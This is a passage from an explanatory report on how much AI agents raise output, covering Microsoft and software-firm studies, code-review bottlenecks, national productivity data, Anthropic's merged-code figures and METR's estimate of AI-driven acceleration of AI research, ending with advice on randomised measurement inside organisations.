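3. They applied that mix to the 115 days after the rollout, to estimate what the adopters would have merged without agents.

The adopters merged 24.0 percent more than this estimate, with a plausible range of 14.5 to 33.7 percent. As a check, the researchers reran the method as if the rollout had happened in October 2025, when most of these engineers had no agent. This gave −1.1 percent (range −10.6 to +8.6), so the method doesn't seem to find gains where there are none. The result could still be wrong if something else affected only the early adopters after January, such as a product launch that kept their teams busy.

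The 24 percent combines several of the parts defined for the accountancy firm. Engineers got a new harness, whatever models ran inside it over those four months, and time to practise. Copilot had been in their code editors for several years, so the figure is a gain over a workplace that already used AI. The comparison engineers could keep using the older tools, so if newer models improved those tools too, that part of the model effect cancels out.

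The gain was 29.4 percent in February and 20.0 percent in March and April, a difference small enough to be chance. It persisted, unlike the gain in the earlier study of Cursor, which had disappeared by the third month. There is no sign that it grew, although practice and newer models should both have raised it.

An organisation's gain also depends on who the adopters are. If half of a firm's engineers take up agents and each merges 24 percent more pull requests, the firm's total rises by 12 percent, provided the adopters were previously as productive as their colleagues. If they already produced 60 percent of the pull requests, the total rises by about 14 percent. At Microsoft, busier engineers were more likely to adopt, so a firm that extends use from half its engineers to all of them should probably expect a smaller gain from the second half.

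How often engineers use an agent seems to matter at least as much as how many of them use one. The gain was about 50 percent in weeks with five or more days of use and 15 percent in weeks with three, both measured against the same engineers' weeks without an agent. If each day of use added the same amount, five days would have brought only about 25 percent. Heavy users may work differently, for example by running several tasks in parallel, as some described in a staff survey. But engineers were probably on leave for part of some weeks without an agent, which would make weeks of daily use look better by comparison. According to Murphy-Hill and colleagues, an earlier Microsoft study that allowed for effort still found gains.

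In weeks with any use, Copilot CLI users merged 24.9 percent more than in their own weeks without it, and Claude Code users merged 11.4 percent more, although public opinion at the time generally favoured Claude Code for this kind of work. The researchers, who disclose that they are Microsoft employees, think that engineers may have used the tools for different tasks, or that Copilot CLI may fit better with how Microsoft works, since Microsoft owns GitHub.

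### How much of the working week involves AI

Most organisations use AI far less than these engineers do. NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* found that 69 percent of businesses across four countries use some form of AI, from 59 percent in Australia to 78 percent in the United States. In *Firm Data on AI*, part of the same research, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues found that more than two-thirds of executives regularly use AI, but for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. By summer 2026 the average had risen to about 2.1 hours.

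Nine in ten of the executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues saw no effect of AI on their firm's employment or productivity over the previous three years. Low use would be enough to explain this, though gains could also be getting lost inside the firm. The executives' 1.5 hours of AI use a week is just under 4 percent of a 40-hour week. If AI made people 30 percent more productive in those hours, and everyone in the firm used it as much as the executives, output would rise by about 1 percent. Few executives could distinguish that from ordinary year-to-year changes in sales. The same executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three years.

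Executives may be a poor guide to how much their staff use AI, though. A tracker by Bick and colleagues, reported in The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* in February 2026, put the share of American workers who used generative AI at work at 41 percent in November 2025, up from 31 percent a year earlier. The share of working hours that involved it rose from 4.1 percent in late 2024 to 5.7 percent in mid-2025. Dividing hours by users suggests that the average user spent between 14 and 18 percent of their working time using AI, or six to seven hours of a 40-hour week.

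Spending is even more uneven. The Atlanta Fed (2026) found that American firms expected to spend an average of $3,108 per employee on AI in 2026, before adjusting for extreme answers, yet more than half expected to spend $200 or less. A small number of firms account for much of the total. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed 734 executives and describe adoption as widespread but shallow. At most firms it consists mainly of subscriptions. Because so many firms already use AI somewhere, intensity of use has more room to grow than the share of firms using it. These surveys would count the insurer as an adopter whether its handlers used the assistant on one claim in a hundred or on every claim.

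### One company's target of doubling output

AI use intensified very quickly at a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged within twelve months. The company did not limit their spending on AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of its developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, while average spending on Claude Code rose from $42 a month in July 2025 to $856.

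Starting to use AI raised a developer's output by about 12 percent in a difference-in-differences comparison with colleagues whose use did not change in the same months. Output then kept rising with the total lines of code the developer had produced with AI, and the gain had reached about 46 percent by April 2026. The heaviest quarter of users gained far more, while light users gained nothing.

Accumulated lines are an ambiguous measure of practice, so this apparent learning curve may have other causes. A developer's total also grows when she gives AI more of her work without getting better at using it, which is a change in intensity. He and colleagues acknowledge that productive developers also build up lines faster, so higher output may be causing some of the use.

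They also tested whether better models were driving the gain. Three new Claude models came out during the study, and if better models were the cause, AI users should have pulled further ahead of non-users after each release. The estimated changes were +17 percent after Sonnet 4.5, about zero after Opus 4.5 and −22 percent after Opus 4.6, all within the range of chance. The same method gave +9 percent for a pretend release in August 2025, when no model came out, which shows how noisy it is. By the time of Opus 4.6, only 36 developers still worked without AI, so the comparison group was very small.

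Pull requests per developer rose about 2.1-fold overall, but He and colleagues could link only a 1.5-fold gain to each developer's own use of AI. The rest of the increase came in early 2026, for all developers at once. Better models, automatic code review or pressure to meet the target could have caused it, and the researchers say they can't tell from their data how much of it came from AI.

### Why more code brings less extra software

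The company's target counted merged pull requests, which customers never see. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) examines how much of the extra code becomes finished software, using records from Jellyfish, which makes software that tracks engineering teams' work. The data cover 718 firms and about 300 million events, such as saved code changes, completed tasks and calendar meetings, from January 2021 to March 2026.

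Firms bought AI tools at different times, partly because security and legal approval takes longer in some than in others. Chen and Stratton used those differences in timing to compare early adopters with late and non-adopters in a difference-in-differences analysis. This works if approval time is unrelated to how fast a firm was about to grow. That is plausible, although a well-run firm might both approve tools quickly and grow quickly.

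Assistants that suggest code as people type had small effects. Code agents raised lines of code by 30 percent, saved changes by 20 percent and pull requests by 23 percent. Chen and Stratton measured finished work by counting issues, which are tasks that a firm marks as resolved once the code is live, and epics, which are whole features or projects. Both rose slightly after firms adopted agents, but the increases could be due to chance, and the results rule out a rise in output of more than 12 percent.

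Pass-through is the share of individual gains that shows up in the organisation's output. Pull requests rose 23 percent, so even the 12 percent limit implies that only about half of the extra work reached that output, and the true share could be much lower. Bigger issues could have hidden a gain, so Chen and Stratton estimated how long each issue would normally take an engineer and found no change in the average.

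They trace the loss to code review, in which another engineer reads a change before it goes live. Suppose that a hypothetical team submits 100 pull requests a week, and that its reviewers have 55 hours a week and spend 30 minutes on each, so they could handle 110. Agents then change the team's week as follows:

1. Engineers write faster and submit 123 pull requests, the 23 percent increase that Chen and Stratton found.
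2. Each one takes more effort to review. In the data, reviews took longer and involved more comments, and reviewers sent a larger share back for changes. If the time per pull request goes from 30 minutes to 33, the reviewers can handle only 100.
3. The team merges 100, as it did before, and 23 more join the queue every week.
4. An issue counts as resolved only when its code is live, so the number of finished issues stays the same.

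A real team would probably respond by moving people from writing code to reviewing it, giving up some of the extra code to get more finished software. That may be why Chen and Stratton's estimates are slightly above zero.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) found the same narrowing among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. It compared each developer who adopted a tool with a similar developer in the same week a year earlier, so that few in the comparison group would already have had AI. The figures below are for developers who use all three generations of tools: suggestions as they type, agents that work alongside them, and agents that work unattended.

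| Stage of the work | Demirer and colleagues, all tools | Chen and Stratton, agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times as many | +30% |
| Saved changes (commits) | +180% | +20% |
| Pull requests | +150% | +23% |
| Projects worked on | +50% | Not reported |
| Finished output | +30% (releases) | At most +12% (issues) |

The columns differ so much partly because Chen and Stratton measured whole firms, where many engineers barely used the tools, while Demirer and colleagues measured the people who adopted them. In both studies, the gain is much smaller at the end than at the start.

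Demirer and colleagues also estimated how tightly human work limits output, using a standard economic formula for two inputs that need each other. Their estimate for the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily one input can replace the other, was 0.25, which is low. With the two inputs equally important (an assumption made here to keep the arithmetic simple), the formula becomes

output = (½ × *w*⁻³ + ½ × *r*⁻³)^(−1/3)

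where *w* is the amount of code written and *r* is the human effort that follows, both set to 1 at the start. Doubling *w* raises output by only 21 percent. Even unlimited code would raise it by no more than 26 percent. But once *r* has doubled too, the same doubling of *w* adds 65 percent.

Gains from AI may also be limited after software is released. In four large app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found that more new apps had generally been appearing since mid-2025, but total use of new apps had not increased. The extra apps may be poor, or customers may need time to find them. If the apps are poor, even a count of releases overstates what AI has added.

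The Productivity Institute's *Businesses are investing in AI faster than they can make it pay*, a summary of research commissioned by a British technology company, reports similar losses in other kinds of work. Gains shrink at each step from a task to a job, from a team to an organisation, and from organisations to the economy, and only one organisation in four has changed how it works to make the most of AI. At the insurer, the equivalent of a reviewer might be the senior handler who approves every payment above a certain amount. If the assistant helps 400 people prepare claims faster but she can still approve only 60 a day, the large claims will wait for her approval.

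### How a bottleneck distorts the split

A bottleneck also makes it hard to tell which change raised output. The hypothetical team now submits 123 pull requests a week, but its reviewers can handle only 100. A better model would let the engineers submit 160, and a new review process with automatic checks for routine changes would let the reviewers handle 160. The table shows how many pull requests the team would merge each week once it had cleared any backlog.

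| | Old review process | New review process |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 100 | 123 |
| New model | 100 | 160 |

If the new model arrives first, the team still merges 100 pull requests a week. A manager who tests the model will conclude that it adds nothing and may cancel the subscription. When the review process changes a few months later, output rises by 60 pull requests a week, and the process gets all the credit. If the review process changes first, it adds 23 and the new model then adds 37. The Shapley method averages the two orders, crediting 18.5 to the model and 41.5 to the review process.

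Clearing a bottleneck can even look like the release of a better model. Suppose the team keeps the old model for six months under the old review process, and about 600 finished pull requests pile up. Under the new process, reviewers can handle 160 a week. Engineers submit 123 new ones a week, so the reviewers use their remaining capacity on the backlog. For the next 16 weeks the team merges 160 a week, 60 percent more than before, with the same model and the same engineers. After that, output falls to 123 a week. Some of the old pull requests would be out of date by then, so the increase would end sooner.

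Trials inside a team can err the other way and overstate the gain. If only half of the engineers get the new model, their extra pull requests take up reviewers' time, so they merge more and their colleagues merge fewer. The difference between the two halves then looks like a gain even if the team's total has not changed. This could account for some of the 24 percent at Microsoft, but the study offers no evidence for or against it.

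The review process is not always separate from the model either. At the company in He and colleagues' study, pull requests tripled while the pool of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer's load doubled. The company coped mostly by automating review. The share of pull requests reviewed by AI rose from about 19 percent to 84 percent, while the share reviewed by a person fell from 89 percent to 68 percent. Human reviewers also commented on fewer of the pull requests they reviewed. Clearing the queue is partly a model effect if a stronger model makes automated review good enough to rely on, but it is a change in practice if the firm could have done the same with last year's model.

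It is unclear how much the company lost by reviewing less. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, but He and colleagues warn that this measure misses defects that take longer to appear. Until those defects appear, quick approval looks like a gain in output.

Review queues don't explain every disappointing result. In Hua's study of the withdrawal of Fable 5, developers mostly merged their own pull requests without anyone else's approval, so some other limit must account for the flat merge rate.

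### The dispute over national productivity

If AI gains were reaching firms' output on a large scale, they should eventually appear in national figures, and American productivity has been rising faster than it used to. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reports that output per hour outside farming grew at an annual rate of 3.6 percent that quarter, although the figure for manufacturing was only 0.3 percent. Quarterly figures are volatile, and the rise over the whole year to that quarter was 2.1 percent, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*.

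Ernie Tedeschi, chief economist at the payments company Stripe, doubts that AI is the main cause of the recent rise in productivity. Axios' *Productivity is booming — but AI may not be the reason* describes his July 2026 analysis. Output per hour had risen 2.5 percent over the previous year, compared with an average of 1.6 percent a year over the past two decades. But total factor productivity, which counts capital as well as labour, had hardly changed. Tedeschi attributes the difference to firms making fuller use of capital they already had, such as factories, server racks and hotel rooms.

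If a hotel fills 80 rooms a night instead of 70 with the same staff, output per hour goes up, though nobody is working in a new way and the hotel has bought nothing. To allow for this, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco calculate a version of total factor productivity that removes the effects of hours worked, capital stock, labour quality and the business cycle, as Klein explains in his newsletter *The Overshoot*. The Economist reported in February that the San Francisco researchers found underlying gains close to zero once they excluded the effect of investment.

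Tedeschi also found that the industries that use AI most have faster productivity growth, but they already did before the pandemic, when good language models were not yet in wide use. He still thinks AI contributes to the growth. One of his examples also makes it harder to separate the effect of AI from that of fuller use of capital. If firms run their data centres harder because more people are using AI, the rise in utilisation is itself a result of wider use.

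Others see AI in the data more clearly. Brynjolfsson argued in February that the economy was moving from experimenting with AI to making structural use of it, and pointed to a small group of "power users" who automate whole streams of work. The same article in Fortune (2026) reports that Capital Economics, a research firm, saw signs of AI in the output of the information and communication industries. A small group of heavy users would fit the survey evidence on spending, but it would have to be very productive to move a national total.

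Chad Syverson, one of the economists behind the productivity J-curve, answers Tedeschi's argument most directly in an August 2026 paper for the Economic Innovation Group. He looks at a longer period and finds that output per hour has grown about 2.2 percent a year since mid-2022, against 1.5 percent in the 2010s, with the same pattern in total factor productivity. Part of the disagreement may come from the measure, since ordinary total factor productivity usually rises when firms run their existing equipment harder, and a version that adjusts for utilisation does not.

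Syverson also accounts for the possibility that AI-using industries were already ahead. For each industry, he subtracted its contribution to productivity growth in 2007–19 from its contribution in 2019–25, which removes any constant lead. Industries with more AI use did improve more, but the link was weak enough that it could be due to chance. Retail was the main exception, with a large improvement and little AI use. Without it, the link is more than twice as strong, though Syverson warns against dropping an industry because it is inconvenient. His later period also begins three years before ChatGPT, so it includes the pandemic and much else.

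He accepts that the faster growth began when investment in AI was still small, so AI is unlikely to have started it, though it may be contributing now. The J-curve is another reason for caution, because firms that are reorganising can look less productive than they are.

Even if the two sides agreed on AI's contribution, the national total would not show how much of it came from better models. Firms everywhere get a new model at about the same time, while their staff are gaining experience and more of them are starting to use AI, so we can't compare them with an economy that kept the old model. Countries differ in how widely firms use AI, which might reveal something about the effect of wider use, but not much about the effect of better models, because countries mostly have access to the same ones.

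The totals also include the building of AI, not just its use. In Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026), James Hamilton credits AI investment with a large contribution to third-quarter growth, partly offset because much of the equipment was imported. Building a data centre adds to output whether or not anyone later uses it well. The Economist notes that tighter immigration rules also raised average productivity by removing many workers from farming and construction, where productivity is relatively low, without making any remaining worker more productive.

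The Economist's estimate of AI's contribution does not separate the effect of better models from that of wider use. Between late 2024 and mid-2025, the share of working hours that involved generative AI rose by 1.6 percentage points. Multiplying that by a gain of 15 to 30 percent per hour gives roughly 0.25 to 0.5 percentage points of extra productivity growth. This calculation holds the gain per hour fixed, so it attributes the whole increase to wider and heavier use. If better models had raised the gain per hour from 15 to 20 percent over the same months, the contribution would have been about 0.5 points instead of 0.25. That difference is far too small to detect in productivity growth figures, which can differ by more than a percentage point between one quarter and the full year.

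## What explains the rise in output inside AI companies?

A slightly better model has no visible effect on national productivity, but output at one AI company has risen sharply. Anthropic's engineers were merging about eight times as much code per day as in 2024, according to the company's June 2026 post *When AI builds itself*. Anthropic's staff get new Claude models before customers do, and the company also makes the harness, Claude Code, so if better models raise output anywhere, they should do so there first. However, Anthropic has an interest in the figures. As Fortune (2026) noted, it published them while preparing to sell shares to the public, although the same post also urged a pause in AI development.

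### Merged code and the dates around it

Merged code per person stayed roughly level from 2021 to 2024. According to Anthropic, it began to climb in 2025, when Claude started to run code instead of only suggesting it for engineers to paste. It climbed faster in 2026, when models could work by themselves for longer. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, gives quarterly figures as multiples of the 2021–2024 average, along with his guess at which models the staff had. The last row covers only part of its quarter.

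| Period | Merged code per contributor | Models staff probably had | Tools and habits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021–2024 | 1 | Claude 1, 2 and 3, from 2023 | Engineers copied Claude's suggestions by hand |
| October–December 2025 | 2.5 | Opus 4.5 and 4.6 | Claude ran code and wrote most of what engineers merged |
| January–March 2026 | 5.8 | Mythos Preview | Claude worked alone for longer |
| April–June 2026 | 8 | Mythos Preview | Claude wrote over 80 percent of merged code in May |

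Although the early Claude models improved a good deal between 2023 and 2024, the amount of code each engineer merged hardly changed while engineers had to copy suggestions by hand. The rise began in the year Claude Code launched, so better models alone don't explain it, and the harness probably mattered. But the models of 2024 might have done little with that harness, and Anthropic has not published a test of them in it.

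Wider use explains part of the growth in 2025. When Claude Code launched in February 2025, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code Anthropic merged, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Kwa thinks Claude wrote most of the code by the end of 2025, when engineers were merging 2.5 times as much as before. Most of the rise since then must have come from engineers getting more code out of Claude, rather than from handing over code they used to write themselves. Either a better model or learning to run several agents at once would have that effect.

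Quarterly averages can't show whether output jumped when staff got a new model or climbed smoothly with practice. Suppose staff had received Mythos Preview 36 days into 2026 and their output had jumped that day from 2.5 to 8. The three quarterly averages would be 2.5, 5.8 and 8, matching the published figures. Output could also have reached the same averages by climbing smoothly as engineers learned to supervise longer jobs, with growth slowing in the spring. Anthropic's chart marks the start of internal access to Mythos Preview, so daily figures would show whether output jumped on that date.

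### From merged code to research output

Code is only part of a researcher's job. To estimate how much more a researcher achieves overall, Kwa uses a standard economic formula:

research output = code^β × other work^(1 − β)

Here β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. Kwa sets it at one half, roughly the median of what people he asked thought reasonable. He assumes that AI doesn't help with the other half, which includes thinking, writing and talking to colleagues. If code rises eightfold and the other work stays the same, research output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. This is equivalent to every researcher doing everything 2.8 times faster. The same calculation gives 1.6 for the last quarter of 2025 and 2.4 for the first quarter of 2026.

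This version of the formula assumes a moderate elasticity of substitution, which is the degree to which extra code can replace other work. Kwa repeated the calculation with other values. Each row of the table fits an eightfold rise in code.

| Elasticity of substitution | How many times faster coding must be | Share of time spent coding | Research output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | About 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
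| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |

The last column barely changes because two effects offset each other. When researchers need code and other work in nearly fixed proportions, they spend the time they save on other work, so code could rise eightfold only if coding had become enormously faster. A much smaller speed-up is enough when code can replace other work, because researchers then spend most of the day coding. The two effects almost cancel because 8 happens to be close to *e*², about 7.4, where a small change in the elasticity has no effect on the answer.

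The estimate depends much more on the guess about coding time. It falls to 2.0 if researchers used to spend a third of their time coding, and rises to 4.3 if they spent 70 percent.

Kwa rules out elasticities below about 0.5 because he doubts that coding is more than 23 times faster or that researchers now spend less than 17 percent of their time on it. But Demirer and colleagues estimated an elasticity of 0.25 for GitHub developers, which in Kwa's formula would require coding to be about 270 times faster. Their estimate compares code with all the human effort that follows it, so it needn't match Kwa's elasticity. Still, the conflict suggests that much of the extra code may be worth less than the code engineers used to write. If so, eightfold is too high a starting point.

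### What a count of lines leaves out

Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". One reason is that AI tends to write longer code for the same job. In METR's early 2025 trial, ten developers who completed tasks both with and without AI added about 1.8 times as many lines when they could use it, with a plausible range of 1.2 to 2.6. If Anthropic's code is longer by the same factor, the true rise in code is 4.4-fold and the estimate for research output falls to 2.1.

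Kwa replies that wordiness can't explain much of the recent growth, because Claude already wrote most of the code when the figure was 2.5, and he thinks the newer models are not much wordier than Opus. He acknowledges that code could become more bloated if researchers no longer have time to read it.

Some of the extra code may also come from "Cadillac tasks" and be barely useful. Kwa's examples from METR include building a tool that draws the dependencies between a project's tasks, and completely reworking a project's statistics for one check. In his formula, each extra piece of code is already worth less than the last, so he would lower the estimate further only if people were making more such code than is sensible. They might be, because writing code with AI can be fun, and he accepts that this distortion probably grows as the tools get faster.

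Changes in who contributes code could also distort the average per contributor. Anthropic counts anyone who has written code in the past twelve months. If salespeople start merging a few lines each, the average falls, and the rise among engineers is larger than it looks. If occasional contributors stop, the average rises even though nobody is working faster. Kwa thinks a large shift of that kind is unlikely.

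The eightfold figure is also an average, and the typical engineer may have gained much less. For example, if nine engineers on a team of ten merged three times as much code as before and the tenth merged 53 times as much, the average would be eightfold. Applying Kwa's square root to each engineer separately would then give an average 2.3-fold rise in research output, instead of 2.8-fold. Heavy use of AI is very uneven elsewhere, so it may well be uneven at Anthropic.

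| Assumption | Rise in useful code | Rise in research output |
|---|---|---|
| Every line is worth as much as before | 8 | 2.8 |
| AI speeds up routine code much more than important code | 8, mostly routine | 2.3–2.7 |
| AI code is 1.83 times as wordy | 4.4 | 2.1 |
| AI code is 1.5 times as wordy, and half of it is nearly worthless | 2.7 | 1.6 |

Kwa estimates about 2.5 and thinks a figure below 2 would need very large distortions. Others at METR disagree. The last row shows a colleague's objection, and its assumptions don't seem extreme. But if AI also makes the rest of a researcher's work 1.3 times faster, Kwa's basic figure rises from 2.8 to 3.2.

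### Why people report more speed than value

Anthropic also polled about 130 of its staff in March 2026, and the median answer was that AI had made them four times as productive. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety group Redwood Research, gives a low-confidence best guess of about 1.55 times, meaning that without AI, staff would have to work about 1.55 times as fast to be as useful as they are with it.

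The gap may come partly from the question. People who are asked how much more productive they are might think of how long their current work would have taken without AI, and METR suspects that Anthropic's staff did. Kwa's assumptions show how much that matters. A researcher used to spend four hours a day coding and four on other work, and now writes eight times as much code in the same four hours:

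- Without AI, her new day's work would take 36 hours, 32 of them coding, so she seems 4.5 times faster.
- With AI, her old day's work would take 4.5 hours, so she is about 1.8 times faster at what she used to do.
- The value of her work, by Kwa's formula, is 2.8 times higher.

All three figures describe the same day. If calculated from the 5.8-fold rise in code at the time of the poll, they would be 3.4, 1.7 and 2.4, and the staff's answer of four is closest to 3.4. Value lies between the two speeds, as it did for the engineer who wrote documents and pull requests. Measuring speed can also leave out some value, such as that of important work she could never have done without AI.

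In METR's survey of 349 technical workers, the median respondent reported a threefold gain in speed from AI. The median estimate of how much AI multiplied the value of their work was 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and respondents expected 2.5 times by March 2027.

The rise from 1.3 to 2 can't be credited to new models alone, because the answers also reflect a new kind of tool and a year's practice. Respondents had used AI for programming for 19 months on average but agents for only seven, so many probably had no agent in March 2025. Those with more experience of AI tools reported larger gains, but they may have been more enthusiastic about AI to begin with.

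The answers may be too high. Respondents gave the March 2025 figure from memory, and programmers in METR's trial from about that time badly misjudged AI's effect on their speed. Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed replied. METR's own staff, who knew about the trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. METR could check public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated it. Anthropic's poll has problems too. In a review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) criticised the company's earlier staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

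### How fast the models are improving

METR's staff also spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August to October 2026, to find out how fast the company's models were improving, which is different from how much Anthropic's employees produce. A lab's models could improve faster because it bought more computing power, even if its researchers worked as before. Its employees could also become far more productive on customer-facing products without improving the next model.

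In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the group concluded that capability on well-specified tasks was growing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The main evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the results:

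| Estimate | Growth compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main estimate, since October 2025 | 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| Figures that METR would not find surprising | 1.3 to 3 times |

METR offers two explanations for the gap between 1.9 and 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later growth, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than other companies' models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the publicly released models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos with no lasting change in pace. The faster growth clearly continues only when the unreleased models are included.

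Benchmark scores are also an imperfect guide to useful work, and Anthropic's models are close to the maximum on more and more benchmarks. In a study listed in METR's *Notes*, project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written code that passed the tests in a popular coding benchmark.

METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thinks that other non-AI factors probably contributed in late 2025. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase, and without AI the pace would have been roughly 1.2 times the old one.

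The public can check little of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of progress in algorithms, to avoid helping competitors. METR disclosed the redactions, and Anthropic's earlier statements give METR's conclusion some support. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, writes that Anthropic's public risk report in August described the speed-up as "not yet" a factor of two. In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure might be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

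Even with full disclosure, the insurer could not answer its question from the 80 percent figure. METR separated AI from other causes of faster progress, but its figure for AI combines the effects of newer models, a better harness, heavier use and more skilled staff. Any split among these four would also depend on the order in which METR counted them.

### How much faster must the researchers be?

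Redwood Research gives a rough way to connect faster researchers with faster progress. It assumes that about a third of AI progress comes from using more compute to train models. The other two-thirds comes from better algorithms, which depend on researchers and on compute for their experiments. With experiment compute held fixed,

pace of progress = ⅓ + ⅔ × (researchers' speed)^0.55

| How much faster researchers work | Pace of AI progress |
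|---|---|
| 1.55 times (Redwood Research's guess) | 1.2 times |
| 1.6 times (Kwa's formula, end of 2025) | 1.2 times |
| 2.8 times (Kwa's formula, spring 2026) | 1.5 times |
| 4 times (Anthropic's staff poll) | About 1.75 times |
| 5.3 times | 2 times |

The merged-code figures therefore imply only a small speed-up at the end of 2025, which fits METR's view that something besides AI was also helping then. By autumn 2026, METR's estimate implies that AI alone had raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. Under the formula, researchers would have to be about 3.8 times faster to produce that. Redwood Research considers exponents from 0.3 to 0.7 plausible, though, and across that range the required speed-up falls from 11 times to 2.8 times.

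In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) arrives at larger numbers. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version. She reasons that doubling overall progress would require better algorithms to arrive two to three times as fast. If researchers and experiment compute matter about equally, researchers would have to work four to nine times as fast, the square of that increase. Easy improvements also run out sooner when research goes faster, so she puts the speed-up needed today at perhaps 10 times. Anthropic staff have informally reported a speed-up of about 12 times. The agreement between the two figures is weak evidence for either, because Cotra calls her estimate very uncertain and self-reports have a poor record.

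These figures are all higher than Kwa's 2.5. His estimate covers only help with code, and Anthropic's models had improved again by October. METR may also have overestimated the acceleration or AI's share of it. Nobody outside the company can tell which explanation matters most.

### Gains that feed back

Unlike the insurer's claims handlers, staff at an AI company build the AI they use, so the cause of a productivity gain affects how long it continues. If researchers work faster because the model is better, they can build the next one sooner, which speeds them up again, but if they work faster only because they are getting used to tools they already have, the gains level off.

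A hypothetical lab with fixed staff and compute shows the difference between gains from practice and gains from a better model. In the first year it improves its model by 10 points. If the gains come from practice, its researchers become 20 percent faster in the second year, another 10 percent in the third and 5 percent in the fourth, and then stop improving. If the gains come from the model, every 10 points of improvement makes them 20 percent faster. The last two rows also assume that every 10 points makes further progress take 15 percent more work, because the easy ideas have been used up.

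| Improvement in the model each year | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practice | 10 | 12 | 13.2 | 13.9 | 13.9 |
| Better models | 10 | 12 | 14.9 | 19.6 | 28.0 |
| Practice, with harder ideas | 10 | 10.4 | 9.9 | 9.1 | 8.0 |
| Better models, with harder ideas | 10 | 10.4 | 10.9 | 11.4 | 12.0 |

After two years the records are the same whether the cause is practice or better models, but by the fifth year the gap is large. The result changes almost as much if ideas get harder to find. Practice then gives a boost that fades, and better models give slow rather than explosive growth. If ideas became 25 percent harder to find with every 10 points, progress would slow down even though each model helped researchers more than the last. Cotra makes the same point about real labs, where hiring and growing compute used to make up for harder ideas. A faster pace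 needs more research labour than hiring can supply, so AI's help has to keep growing just to maintain that pace.

Anthropic argues that the gains could compound even if Claude never develops good research judgement. Breakthroughs such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, come years apart, and most progress in between is incremental work that Claude already does well, as The Decoder reports. But compounding requires each new model to add more than the last. A single large rise in each engineer's output would speed up progress once, after which progress would stay at the new pace or slow again as new ideas became harder to find.

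Some evidence suggests that better models are now part of the cause. Capability growth has stayed above its old rate for about a year, and merged code per person kept rising after Claude was writing most of it. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year, although Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of bottlenecks. But METR also found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, though researchers described "signs of life". People still have to direct that work, and their skill at directing it may account for part of the gain.

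Engineers may also keep gaining from practice for longer than they do in the hypothetical lab if, as Arrow's theory suggests, each new model gives them new problems to learn from. Gains from practice would then keep growing, but only while the models kept improving. Anthropic's figures would look much the same whether its staff were learning quickly from each release or the better models themselves accounted for most of the increase in output.

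## How can an organisation measure the split for itself?

Unlike an outsider studying Anthropic's totals, an organisation can decide who gets which model and when, and draw lots wherever people would otherwise choose for themselves. The procedure has six steps:

| Step | What it identifies |
|---|---|
| 1. Choose the measure of output beforehand | No part by itself, but every part depends on it |
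| 2. Log the model, harness and tenure behind each task | Harness changes, which would otherwise pass for model or learning effects |
| 3. Keep randomly chosen teams on the old model after a release | The model effect on finished work |
| 4. Replay saved tasks on both models | The model effect with requests held fixed |
| 5. Give new staff access on random dates | The learning effect, and the effect of wider use |
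| 6. Cross the model with training | The interaction, for skills that training can teach |

### Choose the measure and keep a log

GitHub tests new models for its Copilot assistant by drawing a small random sample of users and dividing them equally between versions. GitHub's researchers specify the target measures before each experiment, according to *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026). This matters because an organisation that checks 20 unrelated measures has a 64 percent chance of finding at least one "significant" difference between two equally good models. Naming one main measure and treating the rest as warnings is safer.

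The main measure should be close to finished work, such as claims closed and not reopened within a month, rather than time saved. Session logs can be used to estimate time saved by judging how long the same output would have taken by hand. Epoch AI, a research group, made such an estimate for engineers using Codex but treats it only as an upper bound, and METR (2026) treats the estimate for its own staff's coding sessions the same way.

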